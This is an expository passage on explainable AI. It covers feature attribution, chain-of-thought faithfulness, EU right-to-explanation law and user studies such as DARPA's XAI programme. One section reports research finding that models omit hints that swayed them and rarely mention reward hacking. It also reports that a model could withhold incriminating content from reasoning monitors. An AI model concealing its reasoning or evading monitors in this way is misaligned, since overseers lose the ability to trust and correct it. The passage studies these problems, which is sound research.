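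Other impossibility results start from correlated inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, argues that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once ("complete" here describes the ranking, not a sum). If postcode and salary carry nearly the same information, the bank could retrain its model and get equally good predictions from a model that relies on the other feature. A faithful ranking would have to change with the model, so it wouldn't be stable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

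### Attempts to define correctness

Haufe and colleagues think the tests keep misleading people because researchers have never defined what a correct explanation is. LIME's inventors, for example, didn't specify which features it should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as correct by default. In an April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues ask researchers to start with what a particular user needs to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method.

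Their own example of a formal requirement is the statistical association property. A method has it if a feature gets importance only when that feature is statistically associated with the outcome the model was trained to predict:

feature j gets importance ⇒ feature j and the outcome are not independent

Age fails this condition in the blood pressure example, so a method with the property would leave it out. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), by Haufe and others, presents PatternLocal, a method meant to assign less importance to suppressors. According to Haufe and colleagues, PatternLocal and related methods have the property under well-defined conditions and have done better on data with known answers built in.

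The property suits a scientist who wants to learn about the disease, but it is a strange requirement for an engineer who wants to know what the model computes. The model does subtract something for age, so an explanation that left this out would be incomplete. The property also doesn't rule out the bank's salary letter. Salary is associated with repayment, so a method could assign all the importance to salary and satisfy the property even though the model ignored salary. Haufe and colleagues say that the property is necessary but not sufficient for the purposes they discuss, and that different users will need different definitions of correctness. They also admit that nobody can formally prove that a formal definition captures what its users wanted.

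*In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which concerns systems that explain themselves, defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a member of the target group understand something in a given context. This definition would stop companies from calling the salary letter an explanation. But it would also exclude nearly everything anyone can currently say about a large neural network, including true statements that nobody has proved. It seems more useful to keep the ordinary meaning of "explanation", which allows for false ones, and to test for faithfulness separately.

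### Testing written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning is faithful if its steps correspond to the ones that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it and inserted mistakes, and found that its influence on the answer varied a lot between tasks.

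These results can be hard to interpret. If inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected for it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mentions a more general objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, that such tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another rather than how the model works inside.

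In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment, which plants a reason in the question. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, and a claim that someone had obtained the answer without authorisation. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

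Young repeated the experiment with 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The text hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Another language model, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. It was lowest (35.5%) for hints claiming that the model had given the same answer before, and highest (79.4%) for hints claiming unauthorised access to the answers.

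The results depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a procedure that first searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. This put the overall rate at 82.6%. For hints about an expert's opinion, the rate was 97.3% by this procedure and 53.9% according to the single judge. The single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one measure and seventh by the other.

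DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time in the earlier experiment and 74.8% of the time in Young's. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model, so the increase is not evidence that the model became more honest.

A keyword search also found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of the final answers that users see. Anyone who reads only the final answer will therefore usually miss the hint's influence. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the gap alone doesn't establish this, because a short final answer leaves out most of the working anyway.

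Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithfulness without them. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out a further flaw in the hint test: a model that chooses the hinted option might have chosen it anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that tries to correct for this. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% without it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 80 hinted answers, or three quarters. If a monitor (a person or program that reads the reasoning) attributes 60% of the hinted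 answers to the hint, it scores 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. The score is capped at 1. By itself it doesn't penalise false alarms, since a monitor that blamed the hint every time would score 1.

That score measures monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect a particular influence or kind of behaviour from the written reasoning. Incomplete reasoning can still give a monitor the information it needs, so monitorability is in some ways a more modest goal than faithfulness. Changing how a model generates text need not reduce monitorability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared a model that produces text by diffusion, refining many tokens together, with an ordinary version of Google's Gemma. The two were about equally monitorable, even though the diffusion model wrote less reasoning and longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

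OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also reported that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, when a model can control what its reasoning reveals, a transcript with no sign of misconduct is weaker evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

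Some outside experts were more concerned about the design of future models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped architecture, in which the model passes its activity through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation without writing any of it down. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning by reading it.

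## Putting reasons into a form people can follow

Suppose the lender has tested its finding and it is correct. The model approves people who have a steady income and either a clean record or a guarantor. It refused our applicant because she has a past default and no guarantor. Somebody still has to write to her and decide which facts to mention, which words to use, how much detail to give, whether to add a picture, and whether she can reply with questions.

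These choices can introduce mistakes even when the finding about the model is right. The model stores the answer about the guarantor as G = 0, and the letter says "you have no guarantor". If the software also records a blank answer as 0, that statement will be false for an applicant who has a guarantor but missed the question.

Pictures can mislead too. A bar chart of her Shapley values would show her income raising the output by 5/24, and the default and the missing guarantor each lowering it by 7/24. Someone who reads each bar as the amount her output would change if that factor changed would expect a guarantor to raise it from 0 to 7/24, or about 0.29. A guarantor would actually raise it to 1, because either having a guarantor or having no past default would be enough for her. A branching diagram shows this better, but her path through it might read "steady income, past default, no guarantor,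 refused", and she could easily conclude that her income had counted against her.

### One refusal, three audiences

Here is the same result written for the applicant, the loan officer and the developer.

| Audience | Explanation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | "We refused your loan because you have defaulted before and have no guarantor. With a guarantor, you would have got it." | She also needs to keep her steady income. |
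| Loan officer | "Refused: past default, no guarantor. The model approves anyone with a steady income and either a clean record or a guarantor." | How the software decides that an income is steady, and how often the rule is right about borrowers |
| Developer | f(1,0,0) = 0; f(1,1,0) = 1; f(1,0,1) = 1; f(0,0,0) = 0 | What the codes mean, and what the model does with the other four possible applicants |

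The applicant's version is true, but she may read it as a promise. If she finds a guarantor and then gives up her job, the model will reject her application again. Adding the seven words "as long as your income stays steady" would prevent that misreading.

The developer's version doesn't show this condition either, though it looks the most exact. It lists the original case and the three cases that differ from it by one answer. A simpler rule, "approve anyone with a clean record or a guarantor", would give the same four results, so the list doesn't show that income ever matters. To find out, the developer would have to test someone with a guarantor and no steady income.

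The lender could send everyone its whole rule because the rule used only three facts. Real models are too large for that, so an explanation has to leave something out. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) draws on earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues to describe what different people need. Functional understanding is enough to use a thing, such as knowing that flipping a switch lights a bulb. Structural understanding covers how and why it works, such as knowing that the switch closes a circuit and the current heats a filament. Structural understanding takes more effort to acquire, but it also applies to other circuits.

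The applicant probably needs only functional understanding, as long as the lender doesn't change its model before she reapplies. The developer needs structural understanding because he has to predict what a repair will do.

Sokol and Flach also adopt Kulesza and colleagues' distinction between completeness (how generally an understanding applies) and soundness (how accurately it describes a particular event). "You did not meet our lending criteria" applies to every refusal but gives the applicant no information she can use. A printout of every calculation on her form is accurate about her case but won't help her predict the next decision.

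### Why readable rules were not enough for MYCIN

A system whose rules are in plain language can still need further explanation. The classic example is MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s. When the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion.

William Clancey tried to use these rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he found that the rules lacked much of what students needed. One rule, for example, told the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. MYCIN could give the right advice without this information, so its developers had left it out.

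A doctor needs to know the reason for a rule to work out when to break it. For example, a doctor who knows that a drug is withheld from children because it can harm their teeth can work out that the rule shouldn't apply to a child who might die without the drug.

Some of the rules also had a purpose that wasn't clear from their wording. One rule about meningitis in alcoholics checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism. This order kept the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but a student reading the rule would see only a list of conditions. Clancey later built a successor, NEOMYCIN, that represented diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts.

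MYCIN's explanations were faithful, since the program did apply the rules it displayed. Mentioning the discoloured teeth would have made an explanation more useful, but they were the reason people wrote the rule and played no part in the program's computation. A user may therefore need both the system's causes and its builders' reasons, and the explanation ought to make clear which is which. Otherwise a doctor might assume that MYCIN had weighed the damage to this child's teeth against the danger of the infection.

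This gap in the explanation is harder to fill with a trained model. Someone who knew the reason for the tetracycline rule could explain it, but nobody wrote the loan model's rule. If the applicant wants to know why a missing guarantor should count against her, the lender has to study its borrowers to find out.

Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists the work he did decades later for DARPA's XAI programme. He belonged to a subgroup whose task was to present psychological models of explanation to AI researchers.

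### Michie's human window

In 1982 the British AI researcher Donald Michie, writing about programs of the period, described a "human window" of comprehension, set by the brain's limits on both calculation and storage. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, credit him with the earliest account they know of that describes a mismatch between the representations that people and machines use.

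People can follow a decision rule only if it is short enough to remember and takes little calculation to apply. For example, a loan form with twenty yes-or-no questions allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different sets of answers. A table listing the decision for each set would take no calculation to use, but nobody could memorise it. A neural network might fit the same decisions into a few thousand numbers, but each decision would then take thousands of multiplications. People could follow neither of these, even though both give the same decisions. They could easily follow a rule such as "steady income, and either a clean record or a guarantor".

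Falling outside the window can be dangerous. Baskar and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Kopec, who examined the consequences in chess endgames and described real disasters involving machine assistance, including the reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island.

In 1988 Michie proposed three grades of machine learning. A weak system only has to improve its performance as it gets more data, though it may perform superbly. A strong system must also communicate what it has learned in a form people can understand, which Michie assumed would be symbolic, such as rules. An ultra-strong system must also teach people to perform better themselves.

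A lender's model would be weak if it only produced scores, strong if it could also state the rule behind them, and ultra-strong only if it also made the loan officer a better judge of borrowers. MYCIN did not learn from data, so these grades don't strictly apply to it. But its rules were readable and still fell short when Clancey tried to teach with them, which suggests that the step from strong to ultra-strong is large.

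Baskar and colleagues point out that intelligibility in Michie's sense is a relation between the system, its message and the person who receives it. The system may use any internal model, as long as it can communicate the how and the why in a form inside that person's window. A rule that the loan officer finds obvious may be outside the applicant's window, in which case the same model would be graded strong for the officer and weak for the applicant.

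In 2021, Ai and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether a message had been understood, which Michie had not done. They also identified explanations that did harm, an effect to be studied through experiments on users.

### What people look for in an explanation

The human window limits how much an explanation can contain, but not what to put in it. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to address this, because he thought AI researchers were relying too much on their own intuitions about good explanations. He found that people's everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social, and that a cause usually satisfies people more than a probability does. If a loan applicant asks why they were refused, "People with your record fail to repay 30% of the time" may be true, but it doesn't answer their question.

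An explanation is contrastive when it answers "why this rather than that?", even if the person only says "why?". What the applicant is comparing herself with changes the answer:

- Her neighbour has a steady income, a past default and a guarantor, and got the loan. The difference is the guarantor.
- Her sister has a steady income, a clean record and no guarantor, and also got the loan. The difference is the default.

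Both answers are correct, but each would puzzle someone who had the other comparison in mind. Sokol and Flach also stress that people prefer contrastive statements. These are practical because they cut a long list of causes down to the few facts on which two cases differ.

People rarely expect an explanation to include every cause. They select one or two, and tend to favour whatever was unusual. For example, someone explaining a forest fire mentions the dropped match and leaves out the oxygen.

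This habit can mislead. Suppose one applicant in fifty has a past default and nine in ten have no guarantor. Someone writing to her would naturally mention the default, because it is unusual. But she can't undo the default, whereas she could perhaps find a guarantor. The letter would then leave out the only fact she could use, even if the writer had no wish to deceive her.

Miller's findings describe how people explain things to one another, but they don't show that these explanations serve people well. A developer who follows them uncritically will copy the biases along with the strengths. The findings also support different versions of the letter. Explanations are social, so a good explainer considers what the listener already knows. The applicant knows about her own default but may not know that a guarantor would make a difference, so on this ground the letter should mention the guarantor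 first.

Every explanation leaves things out, so a sensible test is whether a missing fact would change what the reader does next. By that test, the lender could leave out the formula and the average applicant, but it would have to mention the guarantor and her steady income. The test's weakness is that the writer has to guess what the reader plans to do.

### Letting the person ask back

The applicant could tell the lender her plans. If she asks whether her brother could act as guarantor, the lender can run the model with G = 1 and tell her the model would approve her. If she adds that she is about to leave her job, the lender can run it again with I = 0 and tell her it wouldn't. These two answers give her the condition that the letter left out, without the lender having to foresee that she would need it.

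Sokol and Flach regard explanation as an interactive process because people want to customise explanations, fit them to their own situation and contest parts of them, much as they do in conversation.

MYCIN's WHY command was an early way to ask follow-up questions, and it shows that being able to ask isn't enough. Each time a doctor typed WHY, the program moved up to the goal that the previous rule served. But the doctor could never learn that the rule against giving tetracycline to young children exists because the drug discolours their teeth. That reason wasn't in the program. A language model, by contrast, will nearly always give a further answer, but that answer may not reflect what the model did.

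Baskar and colleagues tried to specify formally what a successful exchange looks like. In their protocol, each party sends a prediction together with an explanation. The other can ratify it, refute it, revise or reject, and either party can end the session. They infer from the exchange whether a machine's explanation was intelligible to a person. It was if she ratified it, if she refuted it, or if it improved her performance. (They have matching conditions for a machine that has to understand a person.)

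A refuted explanation can still count as a success, and an example involving a chest X-ray illustrates why. A system classified the X-ray as not showing Covid. Its explanation listed five conditions from its path through a decision tree, including a low probability of air-space opacification (cloudiness in the lungs). A senior radiologist objected that the explanation did not mention an opacification in the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid. To make this objection, the radiologist had to understand what the system had claimed. If the radiologist had ignored the explanation, nobody could have told whether it was clear.

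Ratifying an explanation is weaker evidence of understanding. The applicant accepted the explanation in the false salary letter, so it counts as intelligible, but it didn't improve her performance. Baskar and colleagues admit that even confirming or refuting an explanation doesn't always show that someone understood it.

Their protocol also assumes that the two parties agree on when two explanations match. This is manageable when both use formal logic. For ordinary language, they expect that someone would have to define a match, possibly by training another model to judge it. A lender and a refused applicant are unlikely to start with such an agreement.

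### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The law may determine whether the applicant can ask for an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information" about significant decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice held that this amounts to "a genuine right to an explanation".

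The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual profile had led to the refusal. CK seems to have received a false explanation, like the one in the salary letter.

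An earlier ruling had already established that the company owed her an explanation. The Vienna court had to decide what that meant in practice, and appointed an expert, who proposed a minimum list:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

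So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

That list would be useful to an engineer, but the Court of Justice set a different standard. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court did not forbid companies to include a formula, but it did not accept a system's complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing.

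This standard covers both tasks of explainable AI. An explanation must describe what was "actually applied", which rules out the salary letter, however clear it was, and it must be "intelligible", which rules out a printout of the parameters, however accurate. The Court reached a similar combination from the word "meaningful", whose counterparts in other language versions of the GDPR are closer to "useful", "relevant" or "important". It treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't satisfy one and ignore the others.

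According to the Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how it used them. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is known in XAI as a counterfactual explanation.

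The suggestion is practical because a lender can find counterfactuals without examining the model's internals. But a refusal often has several counterfactuals, and the Court did not specify which ones a company should report. A lender that mentioned only our applicant's default would probably not be explaining enough, because she couldn't tell from the letter that the lender had also used her answer about a guarantor.

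### Checking the explanation and protecting trade secrets

The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if people could not check what companies told them. The Court of Justice required a true explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's proposal to give CK a list of other people's scores. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

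Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that a trade secret relieved it of any duty to tell CK more. Austrian law supported such claims by excluding access, as a rule, when it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that a member state can't decide in advance how to weigh access against secrecy, and that the weighing should not leave the person with no information at all.

The applicant therefore gets an account she can follow, and an official may see the material needed to test it. This works reasonably well for a closed box. It works less well for an opaque one, because a judge who receives millions of parameters can make little more sense of them than the applicant could, and would need an expert to run tests on them.

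### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right has a gap where a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer reads the score, weighs it against other evidence and then refuses the loan, the decision may not count as solely automated. (It still may if he leans heavily on the score, as the Court of Justice held in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.)

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers some of these cases. It lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation using the system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Our applicant might be told that a low score led the officer to refuse her, and that the main factors were the default and the missing guarantor.

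The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Cobalt, the annex includes systems for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc concludes that the article matters only when the GDPR gives a person no right to an explanation.

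The text does not define "clear and meaningful". *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" in the Dun & Bradstreet case should apply to this text too. This is plausible because the wording overlaps, but the judgment interprets only the GDPR.

BEUC also wants an explanation to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. Such an explanation would have to cover much more than the main elements of one decision. The lender could fully explain why the model refused our applicant and still leave out whether the model was ever validated. BEUC has called for official guidelines, and for companies to explain such decisions without being asked.

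The date from which people can use Article 86 is hard to determine. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general starting date remained 2 August. The law firm Steptoe likewise notes that dates the amendments don't specifically address are unchanged.

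The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and isn't among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

A bank could still resist a request made today. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so the bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that lawmakers chose which provisions to postpone, and Article 86 was not among them.

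The revised Article 111(2) seems to favour the bank. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the article could keep a private bank's existing loan model outside Article 86 well beyond 2027, as long as the bank doesn't change the design significantly. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, someone whose loan application a bank refuses in October 2026 has a much safer claim under the GDPR, if the decision was automated enough to qualify.

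## Measuring whether people understand

A lender that has written a true and readable letter still doesn't know whether the applicant understood it. Asking her is the easiest check, but her answer can be wrong. She would have called the salary letter clear too, at least until the bank refused her a second time.

Testing people's understanding is more reliable than asking them whether they understand. Researchers can test whether people can predict the system's outputs (simulatability), find its errors, or do a task better with its help. They can also measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation may improve one of these and leave the others unchanged, so a claim that a method "helps users understand" means little unless we know which one the researchers measured.

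### What ratings leave out

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, describes an earlier survey of the questionnaires used in user studies. The questions were mainly about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust, all as the user perceived them.

People's impressions of an explanation are poor evidence that they understand it. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil tested people's understanding of everyday objects by asking them to explain the objects, and found that people systematically overestimated their understanding. Impressions still have some value, because people tend to ignore explanations they find tedious.

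It is also unclear whether a good explanation should raise or lower people's ratings. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interfaces for high-stakes decisions, written explanations seemed to help people understand how the system decided, but did not consistently make them think it was more accurate. That needn't count against the explanations, since a good explanation of a bad system should lower people's opinion of it.

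### Understanding as a set of abilities

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose that researchers treat understanding as a set of abilities. They illustrate these abilities with an AI system that ranks job applicants for a hiring manager.

| Ability | Example | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | The manager sees that "10" is an applicant's rank. | Most studies take it for granted. |
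| Assessing | An applicant can judge whether her rejection was appropriate. | People choose between equally accurate models that rely on different cues. |
| Predicting | A careers consultant can tell how the system will rank a client. | People work out the model's output for a new case. |
| Intervening | An applicant knows what to change before she applies again. | People say which inputs would have to change to reverse a decision. |
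| Explaining | The manager can tell an applicant why the system ranked her low. | People find the source of a model's failures. |
| Designing | A developer can specify a system that meets set requirements. | Speith and colleagues know of no user study that has tried. |

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but the order isn't strict. Someone who knows nothing about hiring might be able to explain exactly how the system produced a ranking without knowing whether the ranking was sensible. Not every explanation should aim for the hardest abilities. Our loan applicant needs to intervene, by finding a guarantor, but doesn't need to design a credit model.

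The philosopher Krishnan objected in 2020 to defining interpretability by what people can do, because abilities seem to be a consequence of interpretability. Someone may also understand a system but be unable to show it, perhaps because she can't put it into words. Speith and colleagues largely concede this. They want a concept that researchers can test, and don't claim to have found what understanding is.

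The opposite worry is that people can pass a test without understanding anything, by repeating a memorised explanation or guessing. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting isn't really explaining, and that testers can expose it by asking people to rephrase the explanation or predict the outcomes of a range of altered cases. This seems right, but it makes the choice of test cases very important.

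### Predicting outputs and finding errors

The small loan rule (a steady income, and either a clean record or a guarantor) shows how much depends on the cases. Three people try to predict the model's decision on each of the eight possible applicants:

- The first always guesses "refused" and gets 5 of 8 right.
- The second has read the applicant's letter and thinks the model approves anyone with a clean record or a guarantor. He also gets 5 of 8 right.
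- The third thinks the model approves anyone with a steady income. She gets 7 of 8 right.

By this measure the second person learned nothing from the letter, although he now knows that a guarantor can matter. The third person looks like an expert because she gets only our applicant wrong. If the test included few applicants like ours, this mistake would hardly lower her score.

Simulatability tests also measure people's knowledge of the world, not only their knowledge of the model. If a model diagnoses a disease correctly most of the time, a good doctor can predict most of its outputs by making the diagnosis herself. Testers therefore need cases where the model is wrong.

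Asking people to find a system's errors tests their understanding directly. Testers usually report precision and recall. Suppose a system makes ten flawed decisions, and a user flags eight decisions, six of which are flawed. Her precision is 6/8, or 75%, and her recall is 6/10, or 60%. Testers need both measures, since somebody who flagged every decision would have perfect recall. But a user who can spot a bad decision may not know what caused it, which a developer would need to know.

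### Joint performance and over-reliance

Most people who use an AI system want to make better decisions, so measuring those decisions seems natural. Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them. The officer can only approve or refuse each one, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right decision.

| How the officer uses the advice | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
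|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of it | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 pieces at random | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |
| Accepts 80 pieces selectively | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |

The random and the selective officer both follow the advice 80 times, so a study that only counted how often people agreed with the model couldn't distinguish them. If persuasive explanations then led the selective officer to accept all the advice, he would gain eight right decisions and lose twelve. This is over-reliance, and he might still rate the explanations as excellent.

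Joint performance can hide the same problem. If the officer gets 70 decisions right on his own, accepting every AI recommendation raises his score to 80, even if he never reads the explanations. The improvement could be mistaken for evidence that the explanations helped.

Whether his judgement adds anything also depends on how good the model is. If p is the share of the advice that is correct, a the share of correct advice he accepts, and r the share of wrong advice he rejects, then

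share of right decisions = a × p + r × (1 − p)

The selective officer has a = 0.9 and r = 0.6. He does better than the model alone only if 0.6 × (1 − p) is larger than 0.1 × p, so p must be below about 0.86. With a model that is right 95% of the time, he would be right only 88.5% of the time, even though his a and r are unchanged.

One remedy is to make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking them to decide first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance. But people don't need to understand a system to rely on it sensibly. *Engaging with AI* suggests that users may find a system reliable because its suggestions are reasonably accurate, without a clear idea of how it works. An officer who has seen the model succeed on hundreds of similar applications has a decent reason to trust it on the next one. That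 record is a poor guide to an unusual application, so an explanation could help him most there.

### The DARPA programme

DARPA tried to test the whole sequence from explanation to reliance. It formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by people who worked on it. The goal was to let end users understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding which of a program's alerts to pursue and operators sending autonomous vehicles on missions.

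*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how the programme divided its work into three problems. Eleven teams worked on the first two, which were how to make models more explainable and how to design the interface that presents the explanation. A twelfth team, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the third, the psychology of explanation.

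DARPA backed three strategies for making models explainable. Teams could modify deep networks to learn more explainable features, build models with a more readable structure, or treat any model as a black box and infer a simpler one from its behaviour. The explanation interfaces varied as much. Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts inside a network to see their effects, then presented the results to the user as a story. A team at Rutgers explained a model by choosing the few examples that would best teach a person how it classified things.

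The psychologists drew up a model of how an explanation is supposed to work. The user receives an explanation, which may satisfy her. It changes her mental model, meaning her idea of how the system works. A better mental model should improve her performance and teach her when to trust the system. The programme could then measure each stage:

- how good the explanation was by criteria set in advance
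- how satisfied the user was
- how well she understood the system and could predict it in new situations
- how well she did the task
- whether she knew when to trust the system and when not to

Gunning and Aha argue that no automatic score can replace these measurements, because an explanation is effective only if it helps somebody. The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, prepared a framework with four conditions. People used the new system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and a control group used a standard system that could not produce explanations.

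Comparing the first and third of these conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, because both use the same model. Comparing the explained system with the standard one tests the combined effect of the model and its explanations, including any accuracy the team gave up to make its model more readable. But in the first phase each team chose its own test problem, so a strong result on a video game and a weak one on image search don't show which team had the better method.

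The programme's manager, Matt Turek, summarised the user studies in slides from July 2021. According to Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI); Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, about 12,700 people took part. Some 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. He drew six conclusions:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only decide.
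- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.
- Measurements can change over time.
- Letting users give the system advice raises their trust significantly more than explanations alone do.

The second and fourth conclusions imply that explanations help with a fairly narrow range of tasks, because users don't need them on easy tasks and may have no attention to spare for them on hard ones. The third is encouraging because over-reliance causes harm when the AI is wrong. The fifth is a reason to be cautious about results from hour-long experiments.

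The last result comes from work at Berkeley on self-driving cars, where advice in the form of written rules also improved safety. But the programme's goal was appropriate trust, so a rise in trust is good only if the system deserved more of it.

Turek's other examples of success measure different things. Radiologists who saw examples chosen by the Rutgers method were better at predicting whether the algorithm would report a collapsed lung than whether the patient had one. This suggests that they knew something about the algorithm beyond their medical knowledge, but it would take a comparison with radiologists who hadn't seen the examples to know whether the examples had taught them. A person with another tool was better at detecting sabotaged image classifiers than the automated systems of September 2020. A third technique raised a classifier's accuracy on pictures of birds from 82.3% to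 85.0% by checking whether it had used the right evidence, which is useful but didn't require any user to understand anything.

### Four kinds of explanation and no clear winner

One of DARPA's teams, at Oregon State University, carefully compared types of explanation. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes the study, in which 124 people with no special knowledge of AI watched an AI play a simple strategy game. The AI controlled a tank in the middle of a map and had to decide which of four quarters to attack.

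One group saw no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, which showed what the AI was attending to. A third saw bars showing how much reward of each type the AI expected from each possible attack. The fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the AI's move before seeing it and any explanation. After about two hours, they wrote down how they thought the AI worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

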